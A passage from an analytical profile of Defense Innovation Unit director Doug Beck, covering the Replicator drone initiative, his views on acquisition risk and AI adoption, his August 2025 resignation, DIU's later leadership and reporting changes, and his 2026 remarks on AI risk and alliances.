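Replicator therefore missed the goal Hicks had set and Beck had endorsed. Its defenders reply that the number of drones was only part of its purpose. Aditi Kumar, who had been Beck's principal deputy, said at the Brookings event that the team had deliberately chosen some new products that might not be ready in two years, to bring new manufacturers into the market. The team also spent heavily on software that lets drones from different companies work together. Allen described an Army brigade that had no modern drones a year earlier and now counted them among its most lethal weapons. These are real gains, but Kumar and Allen were judging their own work, and Hicks had publicly promised thousands of systems.

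In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator from DIU to a new group under Special Operations Command. Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) called this a dissolution, while Hicks and Sherman argue that Replicator's purpose, approach and funding survived.

### Beck's argument about risk

Beck ended his 2024 strategy with an argument he repeated to Congress in both years. He wrote that buying new technology quickly exposes officials to financial loss, broken procedures and embarrassment, all of which they can manage, but that moving slowly to avoid these risks passes a worse one to the soldiers who may have to fight without the equipment. Breaking Defense's *In DIU's new strategy, innovation hub looks to take on more* reported that DIU would take more "real risk," but Beck had used that phrase for the danger to soldiers. At the Aspen Security Forum in July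 2024, he said the way to change a cautious culture was "with success," according to Vergun (2024) in *Defense Innovation Delivering Critical Capabilities to Warfighters at Speed and Scale*.

His position has some historical support. During the Iraq war, Gates overrode his senior officials and rushed thousands of mine-resistant vehicles to the troops. Casualty rates in these vehicles were about 75% lower than in Humvees, so every month of delay would have meant more deaths. But GAO found that the program succeeded partly because it relied only on proven technology, and many of the products DIU wanted to buy were much newer.

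Beck's argument for moving fast is strongest for prototypes. If a $2 million test fails, the Pentagon loses $2 million and learns something. The argument is weaker once the military buys a product in the thousands, because a drone that loses its signal or misses its target can also get soldiers killed. Beck said a lot about the harm caused by delay but very little about this kind of failure, beyond accepting that there would be "inevitable mistakes."

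Replicator showed that this was a practical problem. Several of its systems repeatedly failed in testing, according to DroneXL's (2025) summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Kumar replied to such criticism that tests exist to find failures, and she is right as long as the military fixes the faults before it depends on the equipment. The brigade that praised its new drones also spent about an hour telling Allen's office what to fix. Fielding equipment early is a good way to find its faults in peacetime, but a deadline of 18 to 24 months leaves little time to correct them.

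### Artificial intelligence

AI was one of DIU's main areas of work under Beck, who discussed it almost entirely as something the military should adopt faster. His chief example in 2025 was Thunderforge, a project to help combatant commands use generative AI to analyze information and write operational plans. DIU had awarded a prototype contract and planned demonstrations at exercises with Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. Beck did not explain how officers would check the plans for errors.

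His 2024 strategy and the two testimonies do not discuss AI safety or human control of weapons, although Replicator made both subjects relevant. The Congressional Research Service listed as an open question whether Replicator would follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, which requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Other Pentagon offices were responsible for those rules, and Beck said in 2024 that DIU worked with the chief AI office on AI policy. In all three documents he was mainly addressing Congress and the public about how the Pentagon buys technology, so they are weak evidence of his views on the dangers of AI.

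## Resignation in August 2025 and work since

Rumors that Beck would leave DIU began when the Trump administration took office in January 2025, because the Biden administration had appointed him. He outlasted "several rounds of that gossip," according to Breaking Defense's *Doug Beck out as DIU chief* (2025), and stayed until August.

During those months the new leadership adopted much of his program. In March the office of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo ordering the Pentagon to remove barriers so that the services and combatant commands could buy new technology through simpler contracts. The office also gave DIU's director a part in planning the change. In May Beck testified to a House subcommittee, and in July Hegseth gave brigade commanders more authority to buy drones for themselves. Defense One's *DIU leader exits, leaving behind a blueprint for faster tech* distinguished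 his departure from others at the Pentagon that year because both Hegseth and Republican lawmakers had endorsed his work.

### The last week of August

On Monday, August 25, 2025, Beck wrote in a goodbye email that it was his last day. *Pentagon’s tech innovation head abruptly steps down* (Lippman, Schwartz and Detsch, 2025) broke the story in Politico, citing two people familiar with the matter. Beck gave no reason for leaving. By late that afternoon, DIU's website no longer listed him among its leaders, according to DefenseScoop's *Doug Beck resigns as DIU director*. A Pentagon spokesperson later confirmed the resignation and its date to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

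Defense One reports that Beck "submitted" his resignation the previous Friday, August 22. Both dates can be right if he then left on Monday. Monday is the better date for his departure because the Pentagon confirmed it on the record.

Several senior officers lost their posts at about the same time. Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency; Rear Admiral Milton Sands, the head of Naval Special Warfare Command; and Vice Admiral Nancy Lacore, the chief of the Navy Reserve, in which Beck was still a captain. Albon (2025) noted in *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns* that General David Allvin, the Air Force chief of staff, had announced his early retirement a week before Beck left. These events make Beck's exit look like part of a purge, but Hegseth could have wanted to replace him anyway, since he was a civilian official from the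 previous administration. Lippman and colleagues called Beck the last high-profile Biden holdover at the Pentagon.

Replicator's two-year deadline fell on August 28, three days after Beck left. The initiative was far short of its target by then, but news reports on his resignation do not cite the shortfall as a reason.

### Why he left

The Pentagon has confirmed only that Beck resigned and when. The explanations come from unnamed officials, some of whom told Defense One that he resigned because of political pressure. According to Defense One's newsletter *The D Brief* (2025), Reuters reported on the day he left that Pentagon officials had raised concerns about his donations to Democrats. One defense official said that Beck had hoped to stay in the job and was working to make the handover smooth.

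If that official was right, leaving was probably not Beck's idea. The newsletter went further and called him "ousted." That may be accurate, but Defense One's main article does not report that anyone asked him to leave. It reports only that people in the department widely expected him to be asked eventually, because he was a Biden appointee. The donations could have caused his departure, or they could have hastened one that was likely anyway. A policy dispute seems a less likely cause, since Hegseth had spent the spring and summer extending DIU's methods to the rest of the Pentagon.

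Beck does not appear to have since given a public reason for his resignation. His later biographies list his years at DIU but not why he left.

### Three successors in 13 months

On August 26 the Pentagon named Emil Michael acting director. Michael, a former senior executive at Uber and an investor in startups, had been under secretary for research and engineering since May. Michael Dodd, who worked on energy programs in an arm of DIU, became acting deputy director.

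DIU had answered to Michael's office until 2023, so Albon suggested that Michael's appointment could signal a return to the old structure. Michael denied this the next day, saying that DIU would remain independent and keep reporting to the secretary, and that he would lead it only until the Pentagon found a permanent director (Maher, 2025, *Pentagon tech chief says DIU will continue to report to SECDEF*). But the search and handover took six months, and Michael ran both DIU and the research office during that time, so DIU's independence from that office meant little in practice.

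In January 2026 the Pentagon named Owen West permanent director. West had been an assistant secretary of defense for special operations and had run natural gas and power trading at Goldman Sachs. Like Beck, he had interrupted a business career to serve in Iraq, taking two leaves from the bank to deploy with the Marines. He started at DIU on March 2, according to the unit's *DIU Introduces Five Additions to Senior Leadership Team* (2026).

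West ran DIU for seven months. On September 30, Hegseth announced a new military command for autonomous warfare. West took another leave of absence, this time from DIU, to help set up the command and to run the Pentagon's new office for buying unmanned systems. His deputy, Travis Metz, became acting director. Vincent (2026), in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*, reported that Metz had spent 25 years in venture capital and private equity, and that he and West had both worked inside the Pentagon on the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting project.

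### To whom DIU reports

DIU's reporting line became less clear in January 2026. In a memo dated January 9, Hegseth put Michael, who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer (CTO), in charge of six organizations that he called an "innovation ecosystem." They include DIU, the Pentagon's chief AI office, and DARPA, which funds long-range research. *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*, a notice from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), describes DIU as "operationally aligned under the CTO."

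The same memo made DIU a field activity, the Pentagon's term for a standing organization that provides a service to the whole department. DIU described the change as protecting its mission and authorities.

On paper this looks like a partial return to the arrangement Austin ended in 2023, although the law Congress passed that year made the director a Principal Staff Assistant, and Hegseth could not repeal it with a memo. In his prepared testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2026, West said DIU was both a Principal Staff Assistant under the statute and a field activity that followed the CTO's "strategic direction." In October an unnamed official told Vincent that DIU was "in the same place" in the organization and that Metz reported directly to Hegseth.

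DIU therefore still reports to the secretary, while Michael leads the group it belongs to and sets the group's overall direction. The statute and West's testimony support the anonymous official's account of the reporting line, which would be weak evidence on its own. It is less clear what would happen if Michael and DIU's director disagreed. The director has the legal right to advise the secretary without anyone else's approval, so he could at least take the dispute to Hegseth.

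### What survived of Beck's changes

DIU still reports directly to the secretary, which is the most visible holdover from Beck's tenure. It has also continued his practice of placing staff with combatant commands, and had people in six of them by May 2026. West kept the emphasis on the services as eventual buyers. He created a team to work with them and took on a military deputy, Major General Joseph Kunkel, who had previously planned the future design of the Air Force.

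In November 2025, the Pentagon's new acquisition strategy made the Commercial Solutions Opening, together with the flexible contracts it leads to, the default way to buy software. DIU had invented that process in 2016, long before Beck became director, but making DIU's methods normal practice elsewhere was close to what he had wanted.

The largest change is that West cut DIU's main areas of work from seven to three. When Beck left, they were AI, autonomy, cyber and telecommunications, emerging technology, energy, human systems, and space. Vincent lists the new ones as drones, autonomous warfare, and "kill webs," which are networks that connect many sensors and weapons so that forces can find and hit targets faster. Some of the older work may continue under the new headings, but energy and human systems don't fit there easily. West also described DIU's purpose more bluntly than Beck had, promising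 "high-tech lethality" and a lower "cost-per-kill."

DIU's main drone project is now the Drone Dominance Program, which began in the Office of the Secretary, where Metz worked on it before he joined DIU. The program has $1.1 billion to spend over 18 months, more than twice the $500 million that the Pentagon sought for Replicator in its first year. Companies compete in four rounds called Gauntlets. Military drone operators designed the competition and judge the results, and the Pentagon expects to get more and better drones at lower prices with each round.

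The program directly addresses Beck's complaint about the Pentagon's muddled demand signal, though it isn't his program. Announcing a budget and a series of purchases in advance shows companies and investors much more clearly what the military will buy. Having operators judge each round should also expose faults before the largest orders, although the 18-month schedule is as short as Replicator's was.

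West also promised to "measure everything" and told Congress that getting technology into the hands of troops was "the only measure of transition that matters." This is a better standard than the transition rate Beck used, which counted a small order the same as a large one. But West gave no figure for it in his prepared testimony, so Congress could not use the testimony to compare his DIU with Beck's.

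Beck's effect on private investment is the hardest to judge. Defense One credited Replicator and DIU 3.0 with reassuring investors by opening military work to more companies. An official quoted in the same article attributed the new capital "partly" to DIU and partly to other Pentagon reforms. West put private investment in new defense and dual-use companies at over $200 billion "in recent years," but some of that money may have come before Beck took over. Lippman and colleagues date the technology industry's earlier reluctance to the years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began more than a year before he became director. Beck probably helped attract investment, but the total doesn't show how much of it was due to him.

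Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under Biden, credited Beck with making DIU better at delivering useful equipment by working with the combatant commands on their most important problems. DIU still has staff at those commands, which suggests that Beck's successors also found this approach useful.

### Fellowships, boards and a medal

Since leaving the Pentagon, Beck has taken academic and advisory posts. He is a senior fellow at Yale's Jackson School of Global Affairs and at the University of Tokyo, according to the 21st Century China Center. He has also returned to McKinsey, his former employer, as a member of its Geopolitics Advisory Council. He is back on the board of CNAS and is a trustee of the Rhodes Trust, which runs the scholarship that took him to Oxford.

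The same profile lists the Department of Defense Medal for Distinguished Public Service, the highest honor the secretary gives to people outside the career civil service and the military, but omits the date and the name of the secretary who awarded it. An award from Hegseth would suggest a friendlier parting, while one from Austin would not show how the Trump administration saw Beck.

### AI, China and the alliances

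In 2026 Beck discussed defense technology on podcasts from two research institutes. The United States Studies Centre's *AI, hypersonics and the future of defence innovation with Doug Beck* covered American efforts in AI and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The Centre's summary describes the aim as getting ahead of China or "even" catching up with it, which implies that the United States is behind in some fields. That would fit the warnings Beck gave in office, though the wording is the Centre's.

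Beck's other appearance was on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pentagon's $1.5 Trillion Ask*, published on November 12, 2026. The Trump administration had asked Congress for that sum, the largest defense request in American history, and the Democrats had just won the House and the Senate. The host, Rebecca Patterson, began by asking Beck about the greatest threats to the United States and the world.

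Beck answered with what he called concentric rings of risk. The outermost ring contains threats to all of humanity. He put AI there, mainly because of how it could interact with cybersecurity, the control of nuclear weapons and the manufacture of biological products. The ring also includes pandemics, climate change and the growing demand for energy, which AI adds to. He argued that no country can deal with these problems alone, so the world needs a working international system.

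He thought that system was in danger from outside and from within. The outside threats were China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, a list he considered almost unchanged in ten years, except that terrorism had become less prominent. He stressed the newer danger from within, saying that actions "here in the United States and elsewhere," and the responses to them, now threatened America's alliances.

This answer differs from what Beck said as director mostly in emphasis. His 2024 strategy and two House testimonies treated AI as something the military should adopt faster. In November 2026 he began with AI's dangers and the need for countries to manage them together. These positions are compatible, since a person can want the military to use AI and still worry about AI in nuclear command. But the later answer covers a subject the earlier documents left out and gives more weight to international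 cooperation.

Beck's comments on China changed less. In office, he had stressed 2027 as the date for a possible invasion of Taiwan. On the podcast, he called China a challenge in the near term and "especially the longer term." One phrase in a spoken answer is weak evidence that he had become less worried about an early war, and he also said that the outside threats had grown more serious.

His remark about the alliances is the clearest departure. A serving official could hardly have told Congress that American actions were endangering the country's alliances, so Beck may have held this view before he resigned, or he may have formed it in response to later events.
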